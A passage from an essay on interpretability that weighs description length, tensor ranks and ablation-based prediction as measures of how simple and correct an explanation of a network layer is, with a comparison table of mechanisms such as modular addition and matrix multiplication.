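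Description length also gives the expected result in the other cases. "Add the numbers and take the remainder after dividing by 113" is a short description, although the exact table has full unfolding ranks. The usual rule for multiplying matrices is short at every size. In a language with loops and sums, it is shorter than a list of Strassen's products, even though it performs more multiplications. CP rank is closer to the number of steps a program takes to run than to the program's length.

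Description length depends on the language used. For any two general-purpose programming languages, the lengths of the shortest descriptions of the same object differ by at most a fixed number of bits, enough to write a translator from one language to the other. This limit is useful for very long descriptions, but a translator may be longer than the whole description of a small layer. One can also design a language in which a given lookup table is a single word.

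The three words "gives the capital" are enough to describe the second layer to a reader who already knows the capitals. The target image in Casper's challenge takes 784 numbers to write down, but people recognize it at a glance as a slanted or upright 1. How simple an explanation seems therefore depends on what the reader already knows, so it can't be determined from the weight tensor alone.

No algorithm can find the shortest description of every object in a general-purpose language, so researchers only get upper limits on its length from the descriptions they find. Trained weights also contain noise that would take many bits to describe exactly. A useful definition therefore has to allow some error, which means researchers must again choose a norm and a threshold.

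### Judging an explanation by what it predicts

Some researchers would say that these counts don't measure what matters. In their view, people understand a network of any rank if an explanation lets them predict what it will do, including after they have altered it.

The five-frequency explanation does well by this standard. It implies that removing the key frequencies should make the network fail, and that removing the others should have little effect. Nanda and colleagues found that removing the key frequencies reduced performance to chance, while removing the other 95% of frequencies slightly improved it. *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026) runs a similar test on addition modulo 31. It ranks the frequencies using only the first layer's weights, then compares the effect of removing the top ones with that of removing frequencies at random as a control.

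Prediction also separates the copy from the lookup table, which no rank can do. Someone who tests half of the items and notices that the first layer copies can predict the other half. If the table is arbitrary, testing half of it reveals which outputs are taken but almost nothing else about the remaining items. Description length and prediction are closely connected here because the short rule makes the untested cases predictable.

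But accurate prediction isn't enough. A complete copy of the network predicts every output and responds correctly to every intervention, yet nobody learns anything from it. An explanation also has to be short enough for a person to use, so we still need some kind of count to measure its length. A wrong explanation can also pass tests that cover too few cases. In Drori's experiments with sparse networks, pruning found small circuits that performed a nonsense task the original model had never learned.

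A count can therefore show that an explanation is small enough to read, and interventions can show whether it is right. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim combine the two when they test individual weights, accepting a short program only if it predicts where a weight matters. If the two conflict, accurate predictions should matter more than a low count. A rank-15 account that survives ablation is better than a rank-5 account that nobody has tested. Similarly, the eight-term method for multiplying matrices is no worse an explanation for having one term more than the minimum.

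### The results side by side

The table gives the exact values for each mechanism, with the output mode first in the Tucker ranks. It leaves out the classifier's threshold, and its values hold when the five frequencies have equal weights.

| Mechanism | Rank of one output's matrix | Tucker rank | CP rank | Nonzero entries | Short description |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to a hidden target | 1 | (1, 1, 1) | 1 | Up to 614,656 in pixels | Compare with one picture and its negative |
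| Addition modulo 113, exact table | 113 | (113, 113, 113) | 113 complex, 169 real | 12,769 in numbers, 225 in sines and cosines | Add on a clock |
| Addition modulo 113, five frequencies | 10 | (10, 10, 10) | 10 complex, 15 real | 1,442,897 in numbers, 20 in sines and cosines | Add angles on five circles |
| 2×2 matrix multiplication | 2 | (4, 4, 4) | 7 | 8 | Combine rows with columns (8 products) |
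| Gated copy of n items | 1 | (n, n, 1) | n | n | Repeat the item |
| Gated lookup of n items | 1 | (n, n, 1) | n | n | None in general: list all n pairs |
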